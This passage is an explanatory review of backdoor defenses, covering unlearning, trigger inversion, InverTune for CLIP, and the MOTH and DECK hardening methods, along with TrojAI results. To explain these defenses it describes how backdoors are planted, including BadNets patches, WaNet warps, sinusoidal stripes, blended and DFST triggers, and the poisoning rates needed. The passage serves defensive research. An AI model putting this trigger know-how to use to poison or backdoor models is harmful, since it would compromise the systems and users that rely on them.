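If the planted trigger still works on the copy, both models assign a picture containing it to the attacker's class. So an adversarial example that fools only the copy, or fools the two models into different wrong classes, can't be the working trigger. Wei and colleagues call an example shared if both models give it the same wrong label. They prove that if the trigger fits within the perturbation budget, the backdoor's success rate on the copy can't exceed a rate based mainly on shared examples. This bound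 is at least as tight as the one based on all adversarial examples.

The inner step runs five iterations of PGD to look for a perturbation that fools both models and makes their outputs agree. The outer step updates the copy's weights to minimize the ordinary loss on clean pictures plus a penalty, −log(1 − q), where q is the probability the copy gives to the wrong class that the poisoned model chose. The penalty falls from 2.30 at q = 0.9 to 0.11 at q = 0.1.

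The penalty is low whenever the copy's prediction moves away from the poisoned model's, even if it moves to another wrong class. With a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 99.92% to 6.14%, but the repaired model labeled only 64.89% of the triggered pictures correctly and gave about 29% some other wrong label. In a sign classifier, these errors could still be dangerous, although the attacker no longer chooses the wrong label.

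### Results for the same kind of backdoor

Two experiments together cover Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, weight masking and Shared Adversarial Unlearning, though no single experiment compares all four. Both included I-BAU, and both used a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer network. Wei and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender 2,500 clean images, while Chai and Chen poisoned 5% and gave the defender 5,000. The figures are percentages before and after the repair.

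| Experiment | Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Neural Cleanse | 91.32 → 89.05 | 95.03 → 1.27 |
| Wei and colleagues | I-BAU | 91.32 → 89.15 | 95.03 → 1.21 |
| Wei and colleagues | Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 91.32 → 89.31 | 95.03 → 1.53 |
| Chai and Chen | I-BAU | 87.83 → 86.41 | 97.90 → 11.26 |
| Chai and Chen | Adversarial Weight Masking | 87.83 → 86.94 | 97.90 → 10.46 |

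The success rates near 10% match what Chai and Chen expect from a clean ten-class model, because about a tenth of the pictures they measure would get the attacker's label anyway. Wei and colleagues leave out pictures that belong to the target class, so a clean model scores close to zero on their measure. The methods work almost equally well on this easy backdoor.

The defenses differ more on harder cases. When the trigger varied by picture, the attack still succeeded 63.36% of the time after I-BAU, compared with 1.27% after Shared Adversarial Unlearning and 0.76% after Neural Cleanse. On Tiny ImageNet, the BadNets patch still worked 98.31% of the time after I-BAU. Shared Adversarial Unlearning lowered its success rate from 100% to 0.53%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.23% to 51.52%.

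Shared Adversarial Unlearning worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to their limit on perturbation size. On a scale from 0 to 1, they let each pixel value change by up to 0.2, while WaNet's largest change to an image averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. This can't be the full explanation, because a white patch can change a dark pixel by nearly 1, and the method removed that backdoor. Perhaps the search found smaller perturbations that activated the patch backdoor but none that activated WaNet's.

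### InverTune: repairing an image-text model

CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, has no fixed list of classes. One encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and the user picks the caption whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. Running one inversion for every possible caption would be impossible. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, therefore use adversarial search to find the target and trigger inversion to repair the model:

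1. Compute a universal perturbation and see which label becomes more common when it is added to clean pictures. On a model with "mushroom" as the hidden target, that label's share rose by about 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was about 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.
2. Search for a mask and pattern that move pictures towards the text for that label. Extra penalties keep the mask small and the stamped picture close to the original, both in appearance and in the image encoder's output.
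3. Find the neurons that react most to this trigger and retrain only those, so that they respond to stamped pictures as they do to clean ones. Another term in the loss keeps the match between clean pictures and captions as it was.

InverTune's hardest test was BadCLIP, a backdoor attack designed for CLIP. InverTune lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet pictures from 98.36% to 0.49%, but also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 58.32% to 55.25%. The best of the four other defences tested left a success rate of 17.78%. InverTune used 50,000 clean pictures but needed only 64 of them for the retraining.

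Sun and colleagues also retrained the model on the universal perturbation itself, without the inversion step. Afterwards, BadCLIP still worked on 54.33% of pictures and a blended trigger on 89.92%. In the poisoned CLIP model, adversarial pictures moved towards the target's text, but their features stayed far from those of triggered pictures. This differs from what Mu and colleagues saw in ordinary classifiers. An adversarial perturbation can therefore reveal the attacker's target and still be a poor substitute for the trigger.

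### When the search finds a different trigger

All these repairs train on the trigger the search finds, which may not be the one the attacker planted. In the four BadNets models that Wang and colleagues tested, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly similar. In two face models with Trojan triggers, which the attackers had designed to excite particular neurons, the recovered patch appeared elsewhere and looked different. One planted square had a mask size of 3,481, compared with 311 for the recovered patch.

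Wang and colleagues tried to repair that face model by switching off the 30% of neurons in one layer that reacted most to the recovered patch. This cut the recovered patch's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered patch would have wrongly thought the repair had worked.

Retraining did better, lowering the planted trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 3.70%. But retraining on clean pictures alone lowered it to 10.91%, so this is only weak evidence that learning to resist one trigger protects against another. Chai and Chen also expect their search to return either the real trigger or a different pattern with a similar effect.

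Min-max methods repeat the search after each weight update, which gives the defender more chances to find the planted trigger. But the search still tends to find whatever raises the loss most within the chosen limits, which may be a natural backdoor or an ordinary universal perturbation. Some backdoors survive this kind of repair, and the defender can't measure the planted trigger's success rate without the trigger.

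A search over all classes at once can also miss a trigger that works on inputs from only one class. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor in a digit model by running a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the number of searches by roughly the number of classes. MOTH also searches pair by pair.

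## How does MOTH harden every pair of classes against generated patches?

MOTH takes one pair of classes at a time, finds small patches for that pair, and trains the model against them. The defender doesn't need to suspect an attack, since ordinary models have natural backdoors too. On a small CIFAR-10 network, MOTH roughly doubled the average size of the patch an attacker needs and lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 percentage points.

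### Class distance

Tao and colleagues define the distance from class a to class b as the size of the smallest change that makes the model label images of a as b:

$$d_{a\to b}=\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in a}\,\|T(x)-x\|\quad\text{such that } f_\theta(T(x))=b .$$

In practice the change T is a patch, and its size is the sum of its mask values. MOTH finds the patch by trigger inversion, using the search from Neural Cleanse on 100 images of class a. The patch has to work on 90% of those images. MOTH runs the search three times from random starting points and keeps the smallest patch.

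The MOTH paper's main example is an ordinary ImageNet model from a public repository. A trigger of size 615 made the model classify more than 90% of turtle pictures as birds. The size counts red, green and blue values separately, so 615 is about 205 pixels, or a square of roughly 14 × 14 in a 224 × 224 picture. Making the model classify dogs as cats took a larger trigger, of size 1,058, although most people would say that dogs and cats look more alike than turtles and birds.

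The distance also depends on the direction. On a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network (ResNet20), the average distance was 33 from frog to bird and 51 from bird to frog. The smallest of the 90 distances was 32, from cat to dog. These values vary somewhat with the images used for the search. Over 100 different samples, the distances averaged 57.48, with a typical standard deviation of 4.56. Tao and colleagues' published code prints all the distances as a grid, with a row for each source class and a column for each target.

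### Small triggers in models that nobody attacked

The turtle patch is a natural backdoor, and such patches are common. In a separate study of natural backdoors, Tao and colleagues searched 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 models for patches that send every class to one target. In each model, they found a patch that worked on at least 75% of test images, and the average success rate was 88.31%. An attacker may not need access to the model, because triggers computed on three of the models usually fooled other models on more than 70% of images when those models had different architectures but the same training data.

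That result fits their view that the triggers come from the data, which would make them hard to remove with more of the same data. Fine-pruning, which switches off rarely used neurons and retrains on clean images, hardly affected the triggers.

Natural backdoors occur outside image classification too. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed an ordinary sentiment classifier's prediction on 90% of test film reviews. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports natural backdoors in language models for program code, though these were weaker than planted ones.

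Natural backdoors also cause false alarms when a defender scans for planted ones. In three poisoned ImageNet models, the search found triggers smaller than 900, which is no smaller than the natural turtle trigger and not much smaller than the natural dog-to-cat one. The problem came up in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which teams had to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. According to Tao and colleagues, many teams reported clean models as poisoned in the second round, and the organisers used adversarial training from the third round on to suppress natural backdoors.

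In the fourth round, the best scanner still flagged 32 clean models. After Tao and colleagues hardened these models with MOTH, the scanner flagged only 6 of them. It still detected every poisoned model it had detected before, but the researchers had not hardened those. The test therefore represents an honest supplier who hardens a model before releasing it. It doesn't show that a buyer could sort unknown models by hardening and then scanning them, since hardening a poisoned model may remove the evidence of poisoning.

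*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives natural backdoors less importance. In the second round, counting only each team's best entry, at least half of the teams misjudged just 2 of the 72 clean test models. In later rounds, the clean models that many teams misjudged tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the rest, though not in every round.

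The programme's evaluators also optimised patches on traffic-sign models from the eleventh round. Small patches on the sign that shared no source or target class with a planted trigger never worked on more than 80% of images, while the planted triggers worked nearly every time. The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses had probably not distorted the programme's scores. But these models had already received some adversarial training, and the evaluators kept the patches to set sizes, whereas Tao and colleagues let a patch grow until it worked on 90% of images and then measured its size. Both results can be true, since an ordinary model may have small, effective triggers that are still less reliable than a planted one.

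### Why a perpendicular boundary lengthens both distances

MOTH is short for "model orthogonalization", and the name comes from the geometry of the decision boundary. Suppose that images are points in a plane, that two classes form two clouds of points, and that a straight boundary separates them. A fixed trigger moves every point in a class by the same arrow. The shortest arrow that takes the centre of class a to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. Let D be the distance between the two centres, and let φ be the angle between this arrow and the line joining the centres. If the boundary passes between the centres, the two class distances add up to

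$$d_{a\to b}+d_{b\to a}=D\cos\varphi .$$

For centres 10 units apart and an angle of 60°, the total is 5, or 2.5 in each direction if the boundary is halfway between them. Turning the boundary until it is perpendicular to the line between the centres makes the angle 0° and raises the total to 10, the largest possible for a straight boundary. Both distances then double to 5.

Sliding the boundary, by contrast, increases the distance in one direction by as much as it reduces the distance in the other. If the boundary moves one unit towards the centre of b, the distances change from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4.

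Standard adversarial training only requires the boundary to stay at least ε away from every training image. With an ε of 1, if no image lies within one unit of the boundary tilted at 60°, training does little to turn it. If a few images are too close, the boundary can bend around them and stay tilted everywhere else. A backdoor moves a whole class at once, usually by much more than ε.

This picture is simplified, because real boundaries are curved and MOTH measures patches instead of straight arrows. Adversarial training lengthens class distances to some extent. In an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the distance from dog to cat was 1,598, compared with 1,058 in the ordinary one. After MOTH then hardened the adversarially trained model, the distances for dog to cat, turtle to bird and cat to bird were all between 1,981 and 2,368. The patches also became more recognisable. The turtle-to-bird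 patch contained a beak after adversarial training, and some patches showed a bird's whole body after MOTH, which means an attacker has to add something that looks like the target class.

### Choosing which pair to train

Training against every pair in turn is slow because each patch requires its own search, and some of that time would be wasted. In one CIFAR-10 run, the distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 training steps and then stopped growing, while the distance between deer and horse hardly changed. MOTH therefore estimates which pair will gain most from training.

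MOTH begins with a warm-up that runs one search per target class. For the target "bird", the program searches for a single patch that makes the model classify images from all nine other classes as birds. It records how much the loss falls for each source class, averaged over ten images. Suppose the loss falls from 3 to 0.1 for frogs and from 9 to 0.1 for trucks. Trucks started much further from the target, so hardening can probably improve the truck-bird pair more. The ten searches give a rough score for all 90 ordered pairs of source and target class.

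Once training is under way, the program also scores each direction by its recent growth:

$$v_{a\to b}=\sum_{k=1}^{q}\Big(\tfrac12\Big)^{q-k}\,\frac{d^{\,k}_{a\to b}-d^{\,k-1}_{a\to b}}{d^{\,k-1}_{a\to b}} .$$

Here q is the number of times the program has chosen the pair so far, and d^k is the size of the patch it found the k-th time, with d⁰ taken from the warm-up. If the sizes are 40, 50 and 55, the size has grown by 25% and then by 10%, and the score is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.225. If the next patch also has size 55, the score halves to about 0.11, so the program soon stops favouring a pair that no longer improves.

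The program combines the two scores as (1 − α)U + αV, where U holds the drops in loss from the warm-up and V holds the growth scores. The weight α rises from 0 to 1 over the first 1,000 steps after the warm-up, as the program collects more information about growth. The program picks the pair with the highest combined score in 70% of steps and a random pair in the other 30%, so a pair can still be picked after scoring low on one unrepresentative batch.

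The scheduler treats choosing a pair like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in decision-making under uncertainty. K-Arm, an earlier scanner from the same research group, used this idea to decide which class to search for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues report that it cut scanning time by 62% to 99%.

### Two triggers in one training step

For the chosen pair, the program searches for a patch in each direction at the same time. Let S(x; m, p) be the picture x with pattern p stamped on it through mask m. The search then solves

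$$\min_{m_1,p_1,m_2,p_2}\ L\big(f_\theta(S(x_a;m_1,p_1)),\,b\big)+L\big(f_\theta(S(x_b;m_2,p_2)),\,a\big)+\lambda\big(\|m_1\|_1+\|m_2\|_1\big),$$

where x_a and x_b are images of the two classes. The first two terms make the patches effective, and the last keeps them small. Whenever a patch reaches the required success rate and is smaller than the best so far, the program saves it and adds a little random noise before continuing, to avoid getting stuck.

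The program then stamps the first patch on images of class a and the second on images of class b, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights. It records the two new patch sizes, recalculates the scores and chooses the next pair. Training stops when clean accuracy has fallen by an amount the defender set in advance.

A search from a random start can take several hundred steps, many of which only get the patch to work. MOTH instead starts from the patches it found the last time it chose the pair. The model has since trained against them, but in five pairs that Tao and colleagues examined, an old patch typically still worked on 40% to 60% of images. The search can therefore focus on shrinking the patch, so the program raises λ from 0.001 to 0.2. It returns to the lower value if it fails to find a working patch.

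Training one direction at a time makes the distances oscillate. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with airplanes and deer, the distance from airplane to deer fell between steps 250 and 400 while the opposite distance kept growing. In the simple geometry, this happens when the boundary slides instead of turning. Training against the airplane-to-deer patch moves the boundary away from the airplanes and closer to the deer, and the next step in the other direction moves it back. With both patches in the same batch, the weight update has to increase both distances, and both grew steadily.

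Tao and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the search, where the combined loss is supposed to stop either patch from pushing the boundary too far. This is doubtful, because the weights are fixed during the search and the two patches share no variables, so optimising each patch alone would produce much the same result. The benefit more likely comes from the weight update, which uses both patches together.

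### What each part contributes

Tao and colleagues removed one part of MOTH at a time and hardened the same ResNet20 model on CIFAR-10. The percentages in the last column are averages over all ordered pairs of classes.

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Hardening time (minutes) | Average distance | Average increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 91.52 | – | 53.49 | – |
| Full MOTH | 90.34 | 29.68 | 109.70 | 108.62 |
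| One direction at a time | 90.69 | 35.40 | 94.16 | 78.90 |
| No reuse of earlier patches | 90.65 | 44.72 | 103.45 | 95.59 |
| Warm-up on every pair | 90.44 | 52.00 | 105.28 | 99.53 |
| No scheduler | 88.78 | 120.47 | 111.09 | 112.84 |

Removing two-sided training reduced the average increase in distance the most, from 108.62% to 78.90%, and made hardening slightly slower. It also reduced the loss in clean accuracy from 1.18 points to 0.83, so part of the gap in distance may come from a milder change to the model.

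The scheduler mainly saves time. Without it, hardening took four times as long, lost more than twice as much accuracy and gave only slightly larger distances. The scheduler saves more time as the number of classes grows, but it can also give up more distance. On German traffic signs, with 43 classes, training every pair took 1,683.52 minutes and MOTH took 74.01. The average increase in distance was 201.81% with every pair trained and 112.34% with MOTH, at almost the same clean accuracy. For a defender who could spend about 28 hours on hardening, training every pair would have been the better choice on that model.

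### Why 53.49 and 109.70 don't give 108.62%

The average distance rose from 53.49 to 109.70, which is an increase of 105.1%. The table gives 108.62% because Tao and colleagues calculate the percentage increase for each pair and then average the percentages:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\frac{\hat d_{a\to b}-d_{a\to b}}{d_{a\to b}} ,$$

where n is the number of classes and the hat marks the distance after hardening.

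Suppose one pair's distance grows from 30 to 75 and another's from 90 to 135. The increases are 150% and 50%, which average 100%, but the average distance grows from 60 to 105, an increase of only 75%. The results differ because averaging the percentages gives each pair the same weight, while comparing the average distances gives more weight to pairs that started far apart.

For MOTH, the mean of ratios is the larger of the two figures, so the distance between classes tended to grow by a larger percentage in pairs that started close together. That is useful for security, since an attacker would choose a close pair. Neither figure gives the smallest remaining distance, which would be more informative to an attacker than the average.

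### Where the protection ends

MOTH is designed for fixed patches and works well against backdoors that use them. Tao and colleagues tested it on 59 poisoned models from the fourth TrojAI round, each with a backdoor triggered by a polygon on the sign. With 5% of the training data, MOTH reduced the average attack success rate from nearly 100% to about 1%. But a large patch distance doesn't guarantee protection against triggers that recolour or warp the whole image.

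Natural patches are harder to eliminate completely. In their study of natural backdoors, Tao and colleagues used MOTH's training procedure with a similar patch generator on a CIFAR-10 model. When they searched the hardened model for new patches, the success rate had fallen from 94.99% to 26.93%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. The 2022 version of the study concluded that hardening can remove such backdoors, but the 2024 conference version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, claims only that hardening might remove them "to some extent".

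The geometry also explains why MOTH doesn't protect against adversarial examples. A perpendicular boundary can be far from the centres of both classes and still pass close to individual images, which an attacker can push across with a tiny change. Tao and colleagues found that the ResNet20 model was equally robust to PGD attacks before and after hardening.

A defender who needs both kinds of protection can apply MOTH to an adversarially trained model. Across five such models, trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers, the average distance rose from 153.70 to 229.80. Average robust accuracy hardly changed, going from 47.00% to 47.56%, and clean accuracy fell from 81.88% to 81.30%.

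Finally, MOTH can't push similar classes far apart. In the simple geometry, the two distances can't add up to more than the distance between the class centres. One of the six clean models that the TrojAI scanner still flagged had two classes of traffic sign that differed only by an arrow in the middle. MOTH raised the distance between them by 115%, from 1,842 to 3,964. But that is still only about 36 × 36 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, and smaller than a planted trigger of size 4,215.

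Tao and colleagues therefore recommend that suppliers publish the hardened class distances with each model. Users would then know which classes an attacker could still confuse with a small patch. They could also measure the distances again later. If the distance between two classes had fallen well below the published figure, that would suggest someone had planted a backdoor.

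## How does DECK generate a family of image-wide backdoors to train against?

MOTH searches only for patches, so it hardens a model mainly against them. Because any method of finding triggers can define a class distance, Tao and colleagues could replace the patch search in DECK with an image-processing network that alters the whole picture. An optimiser adjusts part of this network until the attacked model gives the altered pictures the wrong label, and the model then trains on them with the correct labels.

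### Attacks that alter the whole picture

A colour filter may change some parts of a picture differently from others. Instagram's Toaster filter, for example, turns the middle dark orange and lightens the area around it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied blended triggers in face recognition. They assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor its training data. With a fixed pattern as the trigger and about 50 poisoned pictures among roughly 600,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

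Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added faint stripes to pictures of traffic signs. The pixel in row i and column j changes by

$$v(i,j)=\Delta\,\sin(2\pi j f/m),$$

where m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the picture and Δ is their height. With Δ = 20 and f = 6, the values rise and fall by up to 20 steps in six vertical waves. The change is the same for every picture, apart from values cut off at 0 or 255.

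Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warp the picture instead. They lay a coarse grid of points over it, 4 × 4 in their experiments, and give each point a small random shift. Interpolating between the points produces a smooth field of shifts, which they use for every picture. Each new pixel takes its value from a slightly shifted position in the original, or from an average of the nearest pixels if that position falls between them. The trigger is hard to see because warping adds no new content to the picture. When asked to tell altered pictures from clean ones, people were wrong on 28.0% of pictures for WaNet and on at most 7.7% for four older attacks.

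The most complex triggers come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces pictures and another classifies pictures as real or generated. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, trained a GAN to make ordinary pictures look as if they were taken at sunset. The attack, DFST, changes the pixels differently in each picture, and the attacker keeps the generator secret.

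A model poisoned with these pictures may learn only their purplish tint, and then a plain purple filter also triggers the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues prevent this with a procedure much like model hardening. They search the poisoned model for simple triggers, add them to correctly labeled pictures and retrain the model on these, so that it learns to rely on subtler features of the sunset style. A defender who can generate only simple tints may therefore miss the backdoor.

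### Measuring the size of a tint or a warp

Measuring a trigger by the number of pixels it covers, roughly as MOTH does, gives about the same size for a slight warm tint as for a heavy orange one. The largest change to any pixel value is also a poor measure for warps, because moving a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes some values by 255 even though the picture looks the same.

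DECK therefore compares features from a network trained on ImageNet. If a₁ to a_N are the features of the original and â₁ to â_N those of the altered picture, the distance is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\hat a_i)^2 .$$

The rest of the class-distance measurement follows MOTH, except that DECK's generator supplies the triggers.

In an ordinary ImageNet model, Tao and colleagues found a change in colour tone that made the model label 96% of validation pictures of a fish as a bird. The feature distance on one of these pictures was 19.97. Most of the distances they measured for the planted Gotham and Nashville filters in two poisoned models were similar or larger. The natural trigger made the tones of the fish pictures similar to those of the bird pictures, which suggests that the model recognised the bird partly by tone.

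Because the distance squares the differences between features, a 50% increase in distance means that the typical difference has grown by only about 22%. The distance also includes any detail that the generating network loses, so it would probably be above zero even for a trigger that did nothing.

DECK uses feature distance for all of these attacks, though it suits some better than others. In their later study of natural backdoors, Tao and colleagues sort image backdoors into four groups by how best to measure them. They use feature distance for one group, colour filters and GAN styles, and pixel-based measures for the other three.

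### From the original picture to the attacked copy

The generator has four parts, which turn a picture x into an altered picture x̂:

$$\hat x = D\big(\Psi(E(\Gamma(x)))\big).$$

The normalisation layer Γ adjusts the picture's overall colours. The encoder E turns the result into features, the transformation layer Ψ changes the features, and the decoder D turns them back into a picture, x̂, which the attacked model labels. The search adjusts Γ and Ψ while the encoder, the decoder and the attacked model stay fixed.

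Tao and colleagues took an encoder already trained on ImageNet and trained one decoder to reconstruct ImageNet pictures from its features. They used no backdoors to train the decoder, and the same encoder and decoder work for every model they harden. They also considered two simpler designs. One applied a rule directly to the pixels, which could produce tints, but they argue that it couldn't express an abstract style such as DFST's. The other used the first layers of the attacked model as the encoder, but every new model would then need its own decoder, and training a decoder takes the model's original training data.

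The normalisation layer deals with pictures that differ greatly in brightness. Adding 60 to a red value of 10 gives a valid 70, but adding 60 to 200 gives 260, which is above the maximum of 255. For each colour channel, the layer first subtracts the picture's own mean μ_x and divides by its standard deviation σ_x. It then applies a new standard deviation and mean:

$$\Gamma(x)=\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\,\sigma_b+\mu_b .$$

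Suppose a picture's red values have mean 200 and standard deviation 20, and the search has arrived at μ_b = 120 and σ_b = 40. A red value of 220 becomes ((220 − 200)/20) × 40 + 120 = 160. The search uses the same μ_b and σ_b for all pictures, so this layer already acts as a simple colour filter with six adjustable numbers, two per channel.

The transformation layer is a convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. An ordinary convolution uses the same kernels everywhere, and when Tao and colleagues tried one on the Toaster filter, it produced an even tint without the dark orange centre. They therefore divide the feature map into a grid of regions and give each region its own kernels, which let the layer make the centre darker than the edges.

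### A calculation on four pixels

A small example shows what kind of pixel change such a kernel can produce. Tao and colleagues consider a 2 × 2 region with pixels x₀ and x₁ in the top row and x₂ and x₃ below. They use a single channel and leave out the activation functions, which normally make a network non-linear. If the encoder's kernel is (w₀, w₁, w₂, w₃) and everything outside the region counts as zero, the features are

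$$\begin{aligned}
a_0&=w_0x_0+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3, & a_1&=w_0x_1+w_2x_3,\\
a_2&=w_0x_2+w_1x_3, & a_3&=w_0x_3 .
\end{aligned}$$

The transformation layer applies its own kernel (u₀, u₁, u₂, u₃) to these features in the same way. To find the matching pixel changes δ₀ to δ₃, we ask which altered pixels would have given the encoder exactly these new features. The answer is

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta_0&=(u_0-1)x_0+u_1x_1+u_2x_2+u_3x_3, & \delta_1&=(u_0-1)x_1+u_2x_3,\\
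\delta_2&=(u_0-1)x_2+u_1x_3, & \delta_3&=(u_0-1)x_3 .
\end{aligned}$$

The encoder's weights have cancelled out, which works as long as w₀ is not zero.

Take the pixels (10, 20, 30, 40) and the kernel (1.1, 0.05, 0, 0). Each pixel then grows by 10% and gains 5% of its right-hand neighbour:

- δ₀ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 2
- δ₁ = 0.1 × 20 = 2
- δ₂ = 0.1 × 30 + 0.05 × 40 = 5
- δ₃ = 0.1 × 40 = 4

The new pixels are (12, 22, 35, 44). Transforming the features instead gives the same result. With an encoder kernel of (2, 1, 0, 0), for example, the original features are (40, 40, 100, 80), and the transformation layer turns them into (46, 44, 114, 88). Encoding the new pixels directly also gives (46, 44, 114, 88).

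Several pervasive triggers have roughly this form. The kernel (0.8, 0, 0, 0) darkens the region by a fifth. The kernel (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) replaces the top-left pixel with 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5, the value a quarter of the way to its right-hand neighbour. WaNet uses the same kind of averaging, but its shifts vary smoothly across the picture, whereas DECK has only one set of kernels per region.

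### Stripes and other fixed patterns

In this simplified form, the change is linear in the pixels. Doubling all the pixel values doubles the change, and a black region stays black whatever the kernel. Stripes raise a value of 0 and a value of 100 by the same amount, so no single kernel can reproduce a fixed added pattern like this on every picture. Blending in 20% of a second picture has the same problem, because the kernel (0.8, 0, 0, 0) fades the original correctly but cannot add the second picture.

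The full network is less restricted. The normalisation layer adds a constant to each colour channel, and each region's kernels can then raise or lower the effect of that constant. Convolutional layers usually add constants too. If such a constant contributes 10 to a feature, a kernel value of 1.1 raises that contribution to 11, even where the picture is black. The features also have 64 channels, and each new channel can combine all of the old ones. The activation functions let dark and bright areas respond differently.

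These additions make fixed patterns possible but don't guarantee a good match. Six waves across a 32-pixel picture repeat about every five pixels, but a constant has much the same effect throughout a region, so the regions would have to be very small to reproduce the waves closely.

Tao and colleagues tested the stripes on a poisoned CIFAR-10 network and compared DECK with ABS, an older scanner that can search for filter-like triggers. DECK's trigger succeeded 97.00% of the time, and the one from ABS 39.00%. DECK's generated pictures were also closer to pictures with the real stripes, with a mean squared difference of 1,073.41, compared with 1,480.46 for ABS. They concluded that DECK simulates pervasive backdoors better.

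The comparison with ABS supports that conclusion, but DECK's pictures match the striped ones poorly. Waves with an amplitude of 20 change pixel values by a mean square of about 200. If Tao and colleagues used the usual 0–255 scale, the clean pictures were closer to the striped ones than DECK's pictures were. The decoder's loss of detail may explain part of this. DECK also probably found another image-wide trigger that worked on the poisoned model. Such a trigger can still be useful for hardening, but its high success rate isn't evidence that DECK recovered the stripes.

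### Random values in the decoder

The decoder has to reverse an encoder that throws information away. One of the encoder's steps, max-pooling, divides a feature map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. A block with the values 2, 5, 1 and 3 becomes a single 5. To restore the original size, the decoder must expand every value into four again, a step called upsampling. Tao and colleagues compared four ways to do this:

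- The SWWAE method (short for "stacked what-where auto-encoders") records where the largest value was, puts the value back there and sets the other three to zero.
- The "zero" method always puts the value in the top-left corner and sets the other three to zero.
- The "nearest" method copies the value to all four positions.
- DECK puts the value in the top-left corner and fills the other positions with random numbers. These come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation taken from the encoder's own activations.

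SWWAE reconstructs ordinary pictures well, but it records positions from the features before DECK's transformation layer changes them, so the positions may be wrong for the changed features.

The "zero" and "nearest" methods are limited because they fix the proportions between the four decoded values. After upsampling, the decoder applies a kernel (k₀, k₁, k₂, k₃). If the value before upsampling is y, the "zero" method gives k₀y, k₁y, k₂y and k₃y. With the kernel (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5), a 5 becomes (5, 4, 3, 2.5) and a 10 becomes (10, 8, 6, 5). The "nearest" method gives different proportions, but they are also fixed.

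With random numbers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ in the empty positions, the decoded values are

$$k_0y,\qquad k_1y+k_0\varepsilon_1,\qquad k_2y+k_0\varepsilon_2,\qquad k_3y+k_2\varepsilon_1+k_1\varepsilon_2+k_0\varepsilon_3 .$$

If the random numbers are 1, −1 and 0.5, the 5 becomes (5, 5, 2, 2.8), and other random numbers give other proportions. The random numbers stop the decoder from depending on one fixed pattern, but they don't restore the lost detail. Tao and colleagues compare them to dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to make a network more reliable.

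DECK also examines how the upsampling changes a generated trigger's effect inside an attacked model. In a traffic-sign network poisoned with DFST, only the random decoder, out of the four tested, produced pictures that caused internal activity much like that of the real sunset trigger.

### The loss terms

The search for a trigger minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{CE}+\alpha\big(0.001\,\mathcal L_{content}+100\,\mathcal L_{SSIM}+0.05\,\mathcal L_{smooth}+\mathcal L_{norm}\big).$$

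The three numbers bring the terms to a similar scale. The program changes α during the search to balance how well the trigger works against how natural the picture looks.

| Term | What it compares | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (CE) | the attacked model's output and the target label | makes the trigger work |
| Content | encoder features of the original and altered pictures | preserves what the picture shows |
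| SSIM | local structure in the original and altered pictures | preserves outlines and textures |
| Smooth | each altered pixel and the average of its neighbourhood | prevents abrupt jumps between pixels |
| Norm | μ_b and σ_b with the average values for the available pictures | prevents unusual overall colours |

The content term is the same feature distance that DECK uses to measure triggers. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of two images. A uniform change in tone lowers SSIM less than a broken outline does, so it suits triggers that change many pixels but leave the objects recognisable.

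The SSIM term has the wrong sign in the published formula, probably because of a misprint. SSIM is 1 for identical pictures and falls as they become less alike, and Tao and colleagues define the loss term as SSIM itself. With a weight of 100, and leaving α aside, an identical copy would add 100 to the loss and a copy with an SSIM of 0.5 would add only 50, so minimising the loss as printed would favour the less similar picture. But they write that the term limits the difference between the pictures, and that without it the altered pictures can become too different from normal ones. The term they meant must therefore fall as similarity rises, as 1 − SSIM does.

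### Training against the current model

DECK follows MOTH's training cycle, including its choice of class pairs. For each pair, DECK adjusts Γ and Ψ until the model labels the altered images of one class as the other, then trains the model on these images together with ordinary ones. It runs the next search against the updated model.

Where universal adversarial training updates a single perturbation, DECK adjusts a whole rule for altering pictures, with thousands of kernel weights.

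DECK uses 5% of Tao and colleagues' 48,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, which is 2,400 pictures, or about 240 per class. This is enough because the model already recognises the classes and the decoder was ready beforehand.

### Removing one part at a time

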